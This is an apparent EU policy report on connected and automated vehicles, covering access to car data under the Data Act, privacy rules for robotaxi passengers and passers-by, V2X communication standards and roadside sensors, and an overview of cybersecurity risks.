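The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would amend the Data Act to let a company refuse to share trade secrets if there is a high risk that they will leak to countries with weaker protection. It would also let public bodies demand data only in emergencies. Trade secrets became one of the main disputes, and the governments' ambassadors discussed them on 8 June 2026 after months of compromise texts, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would keep refusal as a last resort, after the maker has tried technical and contractual safeguards. If the parcel company's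 garage used software from, say, an Indian supplier, a broad exception could let the maker refuse without having to show that the garage had done anything wrong. Lawmakers were still considering the changes in October 2026, according to *One year of the Data Act* (2026), an event notice from FIGIEFA, the association of independent parts distributors.

The other package is the automotive omnibus of December 2025. *EU automotive omnibus* (Ragonnaud and Wainstain, 2026), from the Parliament's research service, EPRS, lists among the package's measures a power for the Commission to adopt implementing acts on car data management. Such acts normally fill in the details of an existing law, so they could perhaps standardise how makers supply data, but they are a weak basis for a new right, such as access to the dashboard. The Parliament's draft reports on the package were still pending in April.

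### The dispute over a separate law for vehicles

The argument over access to car data began well before the Data Act. In 2018, after a call from the Parliament, the Commission promised to study fair access to car data beyond repair, according to a written answer by the commissioner Thierry Breton (2020). Officials later drafted a law that passed the Commission's internal quality check but stalled before the 2024 European elections, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Let's bring full digital mobility to Europe*, an article by a partner with an interest in the law. In March 2025 the Commission was again planning a proposal for that year, according to Reuters' *EU plans law to give car services groups access to vehicle data* (2025). The non-binding guidance and the power in the automotive omnibus came instead.

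Carmakers want the EU to see what the Data Act does before adding to it, and their European association, ACEA, makes this the first recommendation of *Connected vehicle data sharing* (2025). ACEA also commissioned Copenhagen Economics' *A study on the market for in-vehicle data* (2024), which found too little evidence of a market failure to justify a special law. The best argument against further rules is that a carmaker pays for the sensors, the mobile connection and the servers, and will build less of this if competitors can use it at cost. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies, also urged caution but accepted that cars might need more specific rules.

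The carmakers' argument about timing was good in 2025 but has weakened with each month of experience with the Act. The Copenhagen Economics study appeared nine months before the Act applied, so it cannot show whether the Act works. In March 2026 Caruso reported that the data on offer still varied widely between makers and that standardised real-time data were lacking, according to CLEPA's *EU aftermarket ecosystem calls for stronger guidance on Data Act*. In the autumn it assessed more than 25 makers against 12 specific uses. Caruso earns money when more data are shared, so it is not neutral, but a regulator could repeat its test.

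Parts makers, repairers and insurers answer that when each vehicle maker offers different data, the data are almost useless to anyone serving several brands. If a maintenance service needs five data points, and each maker offers each of them with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, only about a third of makers would offer all five (0.8⁵ = 0.33). In practice, makers that offer one basic value probably offer the others too, so the share would be higher, but an investor cannot know in advance which cars the service will work on. CLEPA therefore wants a minimum set of 40 or 50 data points from every car that can technically supply them. Insurers also object to the price, since €30 a month per car comes to €360 a year, which could be most of a cheap liability premium.

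Motoring clubs raise the interests of drivers. In *Connected car access*, Laurianne Krid writes for the FIA's European branch that cars last 12.3 years on average and that the aftermarket, which supplies parts and repairs after the sale, is crucial to keeping them safe and within environmental rules over that time. *Connected Roads* (2025), from the tyre makers' association ETRMA, notes another gap in the Data Act, which gives no access to vehicle functions. An independent service can learn that a tyre is losing pressure, but the Act gives it no right to show the driver a warning on the dashboard.

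The case for a mandatory minimum list is strong, because it would mostly cover data that makers already have to share on request. Requiring makers to open a car's functions to others is harder to justify. A maker responsible for a car's safety has good reason to limit who can send it commands, and the new repair rules already give garages two-way access for repairs, including remote access where the maker's own dealers have it. That mostly leaves access to the dashboard and similar functions for other services. A law could deal with these separately, so lawmakers could adopt the minimum list without first agreeing on them.

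### What car data have earned so far

The consultancy McKinsey forecast in 2016 that car data could bring in $450–750 billion a year worldwide by 2030. In 2021 it put the annual value at $250–400 billion, though it counted somewhat different things. In 2025 Reuters was still reporting analysts' forecasts in the hundreds of billions.

Companies that tried to make a business of selling car data earned very little. Krid names the Israeli company Otonomo, which resold data from several carmakers. It went public in 2021 at a value of about $1.4 billion, earned $1.7 million in revenue that year and merged with a roadside assistance company in 2023. Its British rival Wejo went into administration the same year. Carmakers may still earn money by using the data in their own repair and subscription businesses, but such income rarely appears separately in the accounts, which makes the forecasts hard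 to check.

Few drivers seem willing to pay directly for connected services. In a 2022 survey of 1,000 people in 11 EU countries, about a third were open to paying for these services, but only 12% would pay a direct fee. If 12% of the owners of the EU's 250 million cars paid €10 a month, revenue would be €3.6 billion a year. If the 12% refers only to the third who were open to paying, revenue would be about €1.2 billion.

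Supporters of a separate law cite a forecast of what restricted access to data would cost. Quantalyse and Schönenberger Advisory Services, two consultancies, produced it for the FIA's European branch. CLEPA's *Joint call for regulatory action on access to in-vehicle data* puts the cost at €26 billion a year by 2030 and €95 billion by 2050, all of it borne by independent service providers. Krid, whose organisation commissioned the work, says that consumers would bear part of the €95 billion.

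That sum is about €380 a year for every car now in the EU, slightly more than today's full price for the most expensive data package Schlehuber mentions. The estimate assumes that every car is connected by 2050 and that no effective rules arrive in the next 24 years, although the repair rules have changed since June. A lawmaker can support a minimum list of data without accepting the €95 billion estimate, because the list would cost makers little if they already collect the data.

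## Protecting the people whose data a car collects

The data that garages, insurers and fleet operators want from a car often describes a person too. A week of location data can show where the driver lives, works and worships. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies alongside the Data Act. The main guidance for cars is *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators. The most detailed recent advice is *Utilisation des données de localisation des véhicules connectés* (2026), which the French regulator CNIL published in June and which covers only location data.

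### When car data are personal

Data are personal if they relate to someone the holder could identify. The EDPB counts even tyre pressure and engine temperature as personal data, because the vehicle identification number can link them to an owner. The EU's Court of Justice held in November 2023 that this number can be personal data for one company and not for another. An insurer can match it to a policyholder, but a toolmaker that has only a list of numbers may be unable to. Similarly, if a hire car breaks down between rentals, the CNIL does not treat its position as personal data.

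Data that stay in the car can fall outside the GDPR. For this, the CNIL requires that the driver start and control the processing for her own purposes, and that the company that supplied the system have no access to the data afterwards. A navigation history that only the driver can open would qualify, but not if the carmaker can copy it remotely.

### Who answers for the copies

When someone books a robotaxi through an app, the operator, the app provider, the carmaker and the insurer may all end up with data about the trip. Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use the data is a controller and is responsible for that use. A processor handles the data only on a controller's instructions.

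The robotaxi operator is a controller because it decides to track the car and film the cabin. The app provider is a processor if it only passes on bookings, but becomes a controller if it uses Ana's trips for its own advertising. The insurer is a controller for the claims it handles. The carmaker can be both a controller and a processor. When a hire firm gets location data through a carmaker's online interface, the CNIL regards the carmaker as a controller for collecting and offering the data, and as a processor for what the hire firm then does with them. The same reasoning should apply to a robotaxi.

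Companies that decide together why and how to use personal data are joint controllers and must agree on who answers Ana's requests. Regulators determine each company's role by what it does, even if the contract says otherwise. A processor may reuse the data for itself only with the controller's written permission and for a purpose compatible with the original one. In the CNIL's example, a supplier of tracking boxes may use anonymised data to make the box more accurate, but may not analyse customers' regular trips to sell a new service.

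Neither guideline was written for robotaxis. The EDPB excludes the filming of public places and commercial passenger transport, though it expects many of its principles to apply to the latter. A data-protection officer therefore has to apply the guidelines by analogy and record the reasoning in an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

### A lawful basis for each purpose

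The GDPR requires a lawful basis for every purpose of processing personal data. The table shows a reasonable starting point for Ana's ride. The storage periods in the last column go beyond the guidance, which sets none for robotaxis.

| Data | Purpose | Likely basis | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Booking and billing | Contract | Billing records, for as long as tax law requires |
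| Pick-up, destination, route | Taking her there and charging her | Contract | A short trip record; the detailed track only until the deadline for complaints |
| Cabin camera | Seat belts, emergencies | Legitimate interest | Nothing, unless she calls for help or the car crashes |
| Street cameras | Driving | Legitimate interest | Nothing, unless a defined event occurs |
| Crash records required by law | Investigation | Legal obligation | As long as that law requires |
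| Street clips | Training the software | Legitimate interest, with safeguards | Short, blurred clips |

The contract covers only the data uses that the service requires, and mentioning a use in the terms does not make it necessary. For example, the operator needs Ana's destination to drive her there, but it does not need to store it a year later.

A company relying on legitimate interest must weigh its need against the effect on people. The CNIL doubts that a hire firm could rely on it to track every car to fight insurance fraud. Location data would reveal only a few kinds of fraud, such as a false report of where a crash happened, and the firm would have to track all its customers to catch them.

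The cabin camera needs particular care because it can recognise faces. The GDPR's strict rules on biometric data apply only when a system processes the data to identify someone uniquely. The annex to Evas and Heflich's report therefore warns that cars might collect face and voice data without the occupants' consent. But a camera that only checks whether an occupant is asleep still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR's ordinary rules. If the operator wants to unlock the car by face recognition, the EDPB would require an alternative, such as a code, and would want the encrypted face template kept on a local device.

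### Consent to read data from the car

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects information stored on a device that connects to a public network. The EDPB treats a connected car as such a device, like a smartphone, so anyone who reads data from it needs the user's prior consent, even if the data are not personal. Consent is not needed if the access is strictly necessary for an online service the user has requested or serves only to transmit a communication.

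Hire firms told the CNIL that their customers are not "users" of the tracking box, since the firm owns it and pays for the connection. CNIL's *Consultation publique sur le projet de recommandation relative à l'utilisation des données* (2026) records that the regulator disagreed. In its view, a user does not have to interact with the device, and where the subscriber and the user are different people, the user's consent counts. By that reasoning, Ana could be the user of the robotaxi during her ride. Because she asked for the ride, the operator can read the position data it needs to provide it, but it would have to ask her before using data from her trip to improve the service.

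Consent must be separate from the general terms, and refusing must be as easy as agreeing. A passenger who refuses must still get the ride.

The CNIL relaxed its position on unreturned cars. It now accepts that a hire firm may collect a car's location without consent to stop a customer from keeping the car, if losing it would affect the availability of the service. It also allows the firm to keep tracking the car after a theft, because the thief is not a legitimate user.

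### Keeping one position instead of a history

The EDPB wants companies to process data inside the car wherever possible and send out only the result. For example, an insurer that bases premiums on driving style can receive a monthly score without seeing each journey. If positions must leave the car, the CNIL generally considers it enough to keep only the latest one, overwriting it each time a new one arrives. A private emergency service may keep the last three to show which way the car was heading. Companies that want to keep more must justify it.

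Several companies objected that a longer history helps them predict breakdowns, detect fraud and settle disputes. The CNIL allows longer storage when there is a specific risk of litigation, but companies may not keep every customer's data for longer in case one of them complains. In December 2023 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the CNIL's penalty against a car-sharing company that had stored customers' positions about every 500 metres.

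Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, left data on about 800,000 electric cars accessible in Amazon's cloud for months, according to CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024). PPC Land reports that the location data was precise for 460,000 of the cars, to within 10 cm for VW and Seat models. Researchers could link these locations to owners' names and contact details. To verify the leak, *Der Spiegel* worked with hackers who tracked a member of the German parliament's defence committee to his father's retirement home and to a barracks, according to Motor1.

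The cars recorded their position each time someone switched them off, according to TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info*. A car parked four times a day leaves 1,460 points a year. If Cariad had kept only the latest point, the leak would still have revealed where many people live, but not their routines. Rounding positions to the nearest few kilometres would have hidden their homes too, and the data would still be accurate enough for many engineering studies. Volkswagen said it had fixed the error and that no passwords or payment data were affected. It is unclear whether any regulator has penalised the company for the leak.

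### Selling the data for another purpose

A company that has read data from a car for one purpose needs new consent to use the data for another, unless a law allows it. For example, the EDPB says that a manufacturer that collects driving data for maintenance needs consent to give the data to an insurer for setting premiums.

General Motors did something similar in the United States. According to the states that sued it, the company signed millions of people up for a programme called Smart Driver, often at the dealership, and presented it as a way to drive more safely. It then sold their data to brokers, who passed the data on to insurers. The data showed when each drive began and ended, how often the driver braked hard and whether they exceeded the speed limit. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million.

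In October 2026 General Motors agreed to pay 36 states $220 million and to ask for express consent. Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that the company had wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them. It later removed them from the programme without telling them, and allegedly left brokers and insurers with the data it had already sold them. General Motors says it ended the product in 2024 and has strengthened its privacy practices. A separate case in Texas was still open in October.

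The company had already settled with California for $12.75 million in May. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), the company earned about $20 million nationwide from selling the data to two brokers between 2020 and 2024. The two settlements together cost nearly 12 times that. Even so, a penalty of that size deters a company only if it expects more than about a one-in-12 chance of having to pay, and Smart Driver ran for eight years before the press exposed it.

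The order from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, may have a longer effect. It bans General Motors from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires consent for most uses of connected-car data for 20 years. The GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive already impose similar consent duties on every carmaker in Europe, but regulators still have to find out when a company breaks them.

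### Faces and number plates in the street

People whom a robotaxi films on the pavement have no contract covering the filming and cannot consent to it. In February 2025 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, announced that it was developing recommendations on vehicle cameras, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty announced the development of recommendations*. It then held workshops with manufacturers, operators and campaigners.

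Carmakers distinguish between using camera images to drive the car and storing them. CNIL's *Club Conformité dédié aux acteurs du véhicule connecté et de la mobilité* (2025), the minutes of a September workshop, records one maker saying that it does not inform passers-by because its cars keep no images. Others doubted that stickers would help, saying that owners remove them and nobody can read them on a moving car. The objections to stickers are weaker for robotaxis, because the operator owns the cars and people often stand next to them. Putting a visible camera symbol, a link to a privacy notice and a contact address on each robotaxi would cost little.

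Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg in 2019. The car was filming traffic to test and train a driver-assistance system, but it had no camera symbol or notice, according to IAPP's *German state data protection commission fines Volkswagen for GDPR violation* (2022). The regulator in Lower Saxony fined the company €1.1 million in July 2022, and Volkswagen accepted the fine, as Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022) reports. Enforcement Tracker lists breaches of four GDPR articles, which cover informing people, contracts with processors, records and impact assessments. None concerns the lawful basis for filming, so the case is no precedent against using road footage for safety work.

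Makers argue that engineers need to see the camera footage to find out why the software missed a cyclist. One maker said that it uploads footage only after specific trigger events, during campaigns limited in time and number of cars. Makers also say that the car itself cannot blur faces and number plates because of the cost and the loss of performance, and because driver-assistance software has not been trained on blurred images (CNIL, *Club Conformité dédié aux acteurs du véhicule connectés et de la mobilité*, 2025, minutes of an October workshop).

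The French drivers' association LDC suspects that "safety" also covers commercial interests. It wants uploads off by default and says that drivers who refuse now risk losing functions at the next update. The privacy association PURR and the motorcyclists' federation FFMC want automatic face blurring that can be undone only to provide evidence. But PURR accepts training on raw images if the company follows the GDPR, according to CNIL's minutes of a July meeting, *Club Conformité dédié aux acteurs du véhicule connecté et de la mobilité* (2025).

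The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The makers' technical objection applies only to blurring images before the driving software uses them, so a company could still blur the stored copy after upload. Makers that have tried blurring tools call the results satisfactory. A regulator could ask a maker to train the same model on raw and on blurred footage and compare how many pedestrians each version misses. If there is no difference, the maker has little reason to keep the raw footage.

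Blurring faces does not make footage anonymous. If 100 cars each upload ten clips a day with 15 faces in each, a tool that blurs 99% of them leaves 150 visible every day. Clothing, time and place can also identify someone whose face is hidden. The company therefore still needs to limit access and storage.

The ePrivacy rules complicate training too. A maker that takes clips from a privately owned car probably needs the driver's consent as well as a lawful basis for using footage of passers-by. A robotaxi operator could avoid the question of whether Ana is a user by uploading training clips only from empty cars. Robotaxis drive long distances without passengers, so the operator would still have plenty of footage.

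### When the police ask for video

American police already use footage from robotaxis in investigations. In 2023 Bloomberg found nine search warrants for Waymo's footage in San Francisco and the Phoenix area, and one for Cruise's. The true number may have been higher, because courts can seal warrants.

In Europe, companies must hand over the data they have when they receive a valid judicial order, but the EDPB does not accept police requests as a reason to collect data. During the CNIL's consultation, one contributor wanted hire firms to keep each car's route until the customer returned the car, in case someone had used it for a kidnapping. The CNIL refused because this would mean storing every driver's movements as a precaution, so some investigations will fail for lack of data.

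What the police can get therefore depends on how long an operator keeps footage. If the car overwrites its street video after an hour, a request the next day yields nothing. An operator should check the legal basis of each request and hand over only footage from the place and time the request covers. The operator may also report a crime it happens to notice.

Crashes need a different rule, because investigators may need more than the few seconds the law requires a car to record. PURR and the FFMC suggested keeping the last 30 seconds before an impact, while hire firms want a minute before and after. An operator can overwrite footage continuously but, when a crash occurs, lock the full recording until investigators have a copy.

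### Sending data outside the EU

The GDPR requires personal data to stay protected when a company sends it outside the European Economic Area. The European Commission has recognised some countries' laws as adequate, including Japan's and Britain's, and companies can send data there without additional safeguards. It has not recognised China's, so a company sending data there needs other safeguards, usually standard contract clauses, and has to check whether Chinese law would undermine them.

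Data stored in Europe is still transferred abroad if someone opens it from outside Europe, as when an engineer in China views footage on a server in Croatia to investigate a software error. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly over this kind of remote access to European users' data. A robotaxi operator with a foreign software supplier should therefore check who can log in and from where. It could have the supplier's engineers work on blurred clips without location data, which would also reduce the security risk.

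### When a Data Act request includes someone else's trips

If a Data Act request conflicts with the GDPR, the GDPR prevails. For example, a car's owner might ask the manufacturer for every location the car recorded in the past month. If his partner made some of those trips, the manufacturer needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for sharing that data with him.

The CNIL recommends optional driver profiles that people can protect with a login. The maker should then give detailed trip data only to the driver who was logged in. If nobody was, it may give the data to the owner or hirer it knows. An abusive partner who owns or hired the car could therefore get the trip data of someone who did not log in or did not know that profiles exist. Several contributors to the consultation raised the danger to people in abusive relationships. One contributor asked for a way to remove a linked account from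 inside the car without the account holder's cooperation. The CNIL recommended only that if an account can be linked remotely, it should also be possible to disconnect it remotely. Makers could add the in-car option themselves.

Robotaxi operators face the same conflict when they request data from the carmaker. The operator is the user under the Data Act, but the data describes its passengers' trips. A garage that services the cars on the operator's instructions can be a processor, in which case it does not need Ana's consent. An insurer that uses the data for its own purposes is a controller, and the EDPB recommends obtaining consent before sharing usage data with such a company.

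The Data Act may entitle the operator to a continuous, real-time feed, which leaves no time to ask each passenger. The operator should therefore request two separate feeds. The first would contain mileage, fault codes and tyre pressure, without positions or exact times, and could go to the garage continuously. The second would contain trip records, and the operator would release one only for a specific reason, such as a claim after a crash.

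## Connecting vehicles with each other and with the road

Most of the data a car sends to its maker or operator travels over the ordinary mobile network. The car uses the same connection to receive information such as instructions from remote staff, map changes, software updates and warnings about hazards its sensors cannot see. An automated car's driving system runs on board, so the car can steer and brake without a signal. But a driverless taxi service can still come to a halt when the signal fails.

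### What stops when the network fails

| Connection | Purpose | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Approving a way round an obstacle, talking to passengers | The car cannot get help in an unusual situation, and German law requires it to stop |
| Booking | Sending the car to its next passenger | The current trip can finish, but no new one can start |
| Map changes | Closed streets, new speed limits | The car drives with an older map and has to notice changes itself |
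| Software updates | Corrections and new functions | Little changes for days or weeks, unless the update fixes a dangerous fault |
| Warnings from vehicles or the roadside | Hazards round a corner or far ahead | The car has only its own sensors |

Only the first two failures stop the service, and short gaps can cause as much trouble as long ones. If the network works 99.9% of the time, a robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day loses its connection for about 58 seconds a day. If each gap lasted ten seconds, a fleet of 100 cars would have almost 600 interruptions a day, and making a controlled stop each time would annoy people across the city.

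An operator can subscribe to two networks. If they failed independently, both would be down for only a millionth of the time, but networks often share masts and power supplies, so the real gain is smaller. The authority and the operator should agree in advance how long the car may keep driving without a connection before it stops.

### Messages that any vehicle can read

The communication in the last row of the table does not need the mobile network, because vehicles can send radio messages directly to each other and to roadside equipment. Engineers call this V2X. Cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS) are the European standards and services for such messages. *Directive (EU) 2023/2661* (2023), which revised the European Union's law on intelligent transport systems, defines C-ITS as systems whose users exchange secured and trusted messages without prior knowledge of each other.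 A Renault must therefore be able to process messages from a Volkswagen with which it has had no previous contact.

Four types of message do most of the work:

- An awareness message gives a vehicle's position, speed and direction, up to ten times a second.
- A hazard warning reports an event, such as a broken-down lorry, with its place and how long the warning is valid.
- A signal message gives a traffic light's current phase and the expected time of the next change. A map of the lanes goes with it, so the car knows which light applies.
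- A perception message lists the objects that the sender's sensors have detected, including pedestrians who carry no radio.

Receivers also need to know that a message is genuine. Each sender signs its messages with a digital key, and a certificate shows that the key belongs to an approved device. The top level of the system is a European list of all trusted certificate authorities, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre currently manages. Cars change their certificates often to make it harder for a listener to follow one vehicle. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but the message can still be wrong if the sender's camera made a mistake.

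The EU reserves radio spectrum around 5.9 GHz for safety messages in transport. Two technologies compete for it.

### Two radios that cannot hear each other

ITS-G5 is a version of Wi-Fi adapted for moving vehicles. C-V2X comes from the mobile phone industry and connects devices either directly at 5.9 GHz or through the normal mobile network.

| | ITS-G5 | C-V2X, direct | C-V2X, through the network |
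|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Up to about 1 km with a clear view, much less behind buildings | Similar, often somewhat longer at the same power | Wherever there is coverage |
| Delay | A few milliseconds, more on a crowded channel | Up to about 100 milliseconds in the 4G version | Usually tens of milliseconds |
| Cost | Radios in cars and units at the roadside, no subscription | The same, but the car's mobile modem can share parts | No roadside units, but servers and subscriptions |
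| Installed base in Europe | Several Volkswagen models since 2019, most roadside units | Hardly any production cars | Most new cars have a mobile connection |

In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) measured the delay and range of direct messages at a junction in Dresden. The delay averaged 3 milliseconds and never exceeded 5, and the range was more than 1 km with a clear view. Their equipment supports both radios, but they do not report separate results for each, so the trial does not show which is better.

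Compatibility matters much more than delay in choosing between the two radios. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 cm in 5 milliseconds and 1.4 m in 100 milliseconds, a difference that rarely matters for a warning that arrives seconds ahead. If 10% of cars have V2X, both cars have it in only 1% of encounters between two cars. If half of the equipped cars use one radio and half use the other, the two cars can communicate directly in only 0.5% of encounters.

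### Why the Council stopped the 2019 rules

In March 2019 the Commission adopted a regulation for C-ITS that favoured ITS-G5, a Wi-Fi-based technology, for short-range messages. The regulation would take effect unless Parliament or the Council objected. BMW and Daimler supported the competing mobile technology, while Volkswagen, Toyota and Renault supported Wi-Fi, according to Mondaq's *EU Council Rejects European Commission's WiFi Plans For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles*.

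The mobile industry campaigned hard against the regulation. *Europe should avoid a false start on C-ITS* (2019), an open letter from the industry groups ETNO, 5GAA and GSMA, argued that the regulation ignored newer technology and that the Council's own lawyers doubted whether parts of it were lawful. Supporters of ITS-G5 could answer that the technology was ready for sale and that waiting would leave cars unable to communicate for years.

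Opposition grew quickly once governments had the lawyers' opinion. On 26 June, seven governments wanted to object, four supported the regulation and many were still studying the opinion, according to the Council of the European Union's *Decision to raise objections to the delegated act* (2019). Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019) reports that 21 opposed it eight days later. The legal doubts therefore probably mattered as much as the choice of radio. The Council formally objected on 8 July.

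Parliament let the regulation on connected cars pass in April, after one of its committees had voted against it, according to IT Pro's *EU Commission's connected car plans rejected by member states*. The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States’ 2025 ITS reports* (2026) wrongly states that Parliament, like the member states, rejected it.

The Council's decision let both technologies keep competing but did not produce a common one. The 2023 directive forbids rules that impose or favour one technology and calls for systems that can work side by side. A road authority that wants to reach every connected car may need dual-radio roadside units, which are already on sale.

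### What road authorities must do, and by when

The revised directive mainly requires countries to publish in computer-readable form what their authorities already know about their roads. The trans-European network in the table consists of the EU's main long-distance roads, and its "core" is the most important part.

| Deadline | Information | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Speed limits, tunnel and bridge access, lorry restrictions, closures, roadworks | Core network |
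| 31 December 2025 | Detected hazards, such as obstacles, accident sites and wrong-way drivers | Whole network and other motorways |
| 31 December 2026 | Speed limits, access conditions and restrictions | Rest of the network, other motorways, main roads with more than 8,500 vehicles a day, and roads in listed cities |
| 31 December 2026 | Closures and roadworks; a safety warning service for road users | Rest of the network; whole network for the service |
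| 31 December 2027 | Older limits and restrictions that have not changed since 2025 | Core network |
| 31 December 2028 | Older limits and restrictions elsewhere; temporary traffic management | Roads in the 2026 row for limits; whole network for traffic management |

A country may leave out city streets that carry 7,000 or fewer vehicles a day, but must tell the Commission by the end of December 2026 if it does. A robotaxi operator should ask whether a country has done this, because its cars will often use such streets. CROW's *ITS-Directive* (2026), a Dutch guide for road authorities, compares the directive's list with the one in the EU's separate regulation on real-time traffic information, which authorities must also follow.

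Data on closures and roadworks are probably the most valuable to automated cars. A correct, current list could have helped prevent Waymo's cars from driving into closed lanes. But the European Commission found in April that a few countries published no such data, and that most reported no checks or enforcement. It also found that 17 countries offered the safety warning service on more than 90% of the network, three on less than 30% and seven not at all. Those seven have until the end of December to start offering it.

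The directive does not require anyone to install roadside equipment. Each country decides whether to deploy C-ITS, but a country that does must follow the Commission's specifications where they exist.

### What is on the road in 2026

By January 2026, European road authorities had installed about 5,900 C-ITS roadside units, 3,900 of them on the trans-European network. More than 4,200 of the authorities' own vehicles, including warning trailers and ambulances, had radios. C-ITS services covered 32,700 km of the network, including 12,000 km served only through mobile networks.

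Roads counted as covered still have gaps in reception. The remaining 20,700 km have one unit for every 5.3 km. Even if each unit reaches 1 km in both directions, a car can receive messages on only 2 km out of every 5.3. This is enough to announce roadworks well ahead, but not to report an obstacle that has just appeared between two units. Some countries also concluded that their services no longer count as C-ITS, because their messages were not secured as the directive requires.

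In 2024 the European Commission reported more than 100,000 km of covered roads and 50 cities deploying the technology. The 100,000 km is not limited to the trans-European network, so the two distances do not show a decline.

Few cars can use the direct messages. Volkswagen has probably sold well over a million cars with ITS-G5, but even two million would be less than 1% of the EU's cars. Roadside units therefore help more at this stage than messages between cars, which require both cars to have the radio.

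### A pedestrian behind a bus

An automated car drives at 50 km/h past a bus at a stop. A woman crosses in front of the bus, and the car first detects her when she steps out 15 m ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 20.7 m to stop, so it hits her at 32 km/h.

Each second of earlier warning gives the car another 14 m in which to stop. It was 5.7 m short, so a warning 0.41 seconds earlier would have been enough. At 5 km/h, the pedestrian needs about 1.8 seconds to cross the front of a bus 2.5 m wide, and a camera on the other side of the road can detect her throughout. If detecting her and sending the message takes 0.3 seconds, the car receives the warning 1.5 seconds before its own sensors could detect her. That gives it an extra 21 m, more than enough to stop in time.

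The car could also have slowed down without receiving a warning. It can stop within 15 m from 41 km/h, and driving at that speed for 50 m beside the bus adds less than a second to its trip. The connection mainly saves time for a car that always slows down when its view is blocked. It could improve safety more in cars with human drivers, who often don't slow down.

The connection can make driving more dangerous if a car keeps going at 50 km/h because the junction has reported nobody on the road. An empty report may mean that the road is clear or that the camera is broken. A car should therefore use these reports only as a reason to be more careful.

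### What the trials have measured

Wan and colleagues tested two cars and two sets of roadside sensors in real traffic, labelling more than 2,400 frames by hand. They scored pedestrian detection on a scale up to 100 that penalises missed people and false alarms. The score was 55.6 with the car's lidar alone, 65.3 when the car combined its lidar and cameras, and 65.8 when it also received data from outside the car. They report an 18% improvement, but about 95% of it came from combining the car's own lidar and cameras.

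The shared data may have added so little because few pedestrians were hidden in these drives. The car's lidar alone found about 98% of pedestrians, though with more false alarms. On a public dataset in which the car missed far more people, data from outside the car raised the score from 24.8 to 30.9. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the junction, and a city should measure how often people are hidden before it buys sensors. Lidar alone was best at following the same pedestrian from one frame to the next, so merging data from several sources can also introduce errors.

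One German example is KIVI, a publicly funded project in Ingolstadt that ran from October 2020 to June 2024. Its partners fitted three busy junctions with thermal cameras 8 m above the ground and lidar sensors at about 4.5 m, according to Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt's *Artificial intelligence to make intersections in Ingolstadt safer*. These sensors cannot recognise faces or number plates, which avoids many of the privacy problems of street cameras. The KIVI Projektkonsortium's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)* describes plans to adjust green phases to demand, advise bus drivers on speed and warn people by light and sound, for example when a lorry turns right.

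Botsch and Huber, whose university was a partner in the KIVI project, cite it as practical evidence that such junctions can detect dangerous situations early, but they give no figures for warnings or crashes avoided. Crash counts could hardly show whether the junctions improve safety. If the three junctions together had 15 injury crashes a year, a 20% reduction would be three crashes, less than the normal variation from year to year. Near misses would be a better measure, and the sensors could count them.

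### Who should pay for the roadside

The main argument for public investment is that one set of roadside sensors can serve cars from every manufacturer and cover places that no car's own sensors can. Botsch and Huber add that roadside sensors can observe automated vehicles from outside. A city would then have its own record of what robotaxis do at a junction and would not have to rely on the operator's.

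The equipment can also help people without a connected car. In Potsdam, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested a junction that detects pedestrians and gives slow walkers or large groups a longer green light. DLR's April presentation *Local Traffic Safety Analyzer (LTSA+)* (2026) still describes it as a prototype.

One argument against roadside sensors is that most streets will never have them, and an automated car has to be safe there too. Botsch and Huber agree that they are not a precondition for automated driving. The sensors also need maintenance. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a leaf over part of a camera lens cut the camera's detection score from 0.65 to 0.28.

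Radio technology also becomes outdated. EU law requires new car models to have eCall, which automatically calls the emergency number after a crash. Older eCall systems depend on 2G and 3G networks, which operators are switching off while the cars are still in use. A city that buys roadside units that support only one radio technology takes a similar risk.

The money for connected-car sensors could instead go to other road safety measures. Finland attributes a 4.4% reduction in injury and fatal crashes on its main roads to traffic management and information systems, and 7.2% to speed cameras and traffic signal control. Lithuania reports about 40% fewer injuries after it began measuring drivers' average speed. Countries often install average-speed cameras where crashes have been unusually frequent, so some of Lithuania's reduction would have happened without them. Even so, connected-car sensors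 have no comparable result yet.

A road authority should therefore start with accurate digital data on closures and speed limits, which the law already requires and every connected car can use. Sensors make sense at a few junctions where parked buses or buildings often hide pedestrians, preferably installed when the traffic lights need replacing. If an operator wants its cars to drive faster at a junction because sensors cover it, the operator should pay for them and explain in its safety case what the cars do when the sensors fail.

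## Securing connected vehicles against attack and foreign control

A car that accepts messages and updates from outside might also accept them from an attacker. In 2021 the annex to Evas and Heflich's report still listed cybersecurity as a gap in EU law, because the vehicle rules on it were pending. Those rules now apply to every new car and deal fairly well with outsiders who break in, but much less well with a manufacturer whose government might order it to misuse the access it already has.

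### What an attacker could reach

| Way in | Possible harm | Cars at risk | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car's radio links or sockets | Theft; at worst, interference with driving | One at a time, but the whole model may share the flaw | An update to each car |
| The maker's server | Finding, unlocking or starting cars; copying owners' data, as could have happened in the Cariad leak | Every car that connects to it | A change on the server |
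| The update system | New driving software, or cars that won't start | The whole fleet | Another update, if the maker still controls the system |

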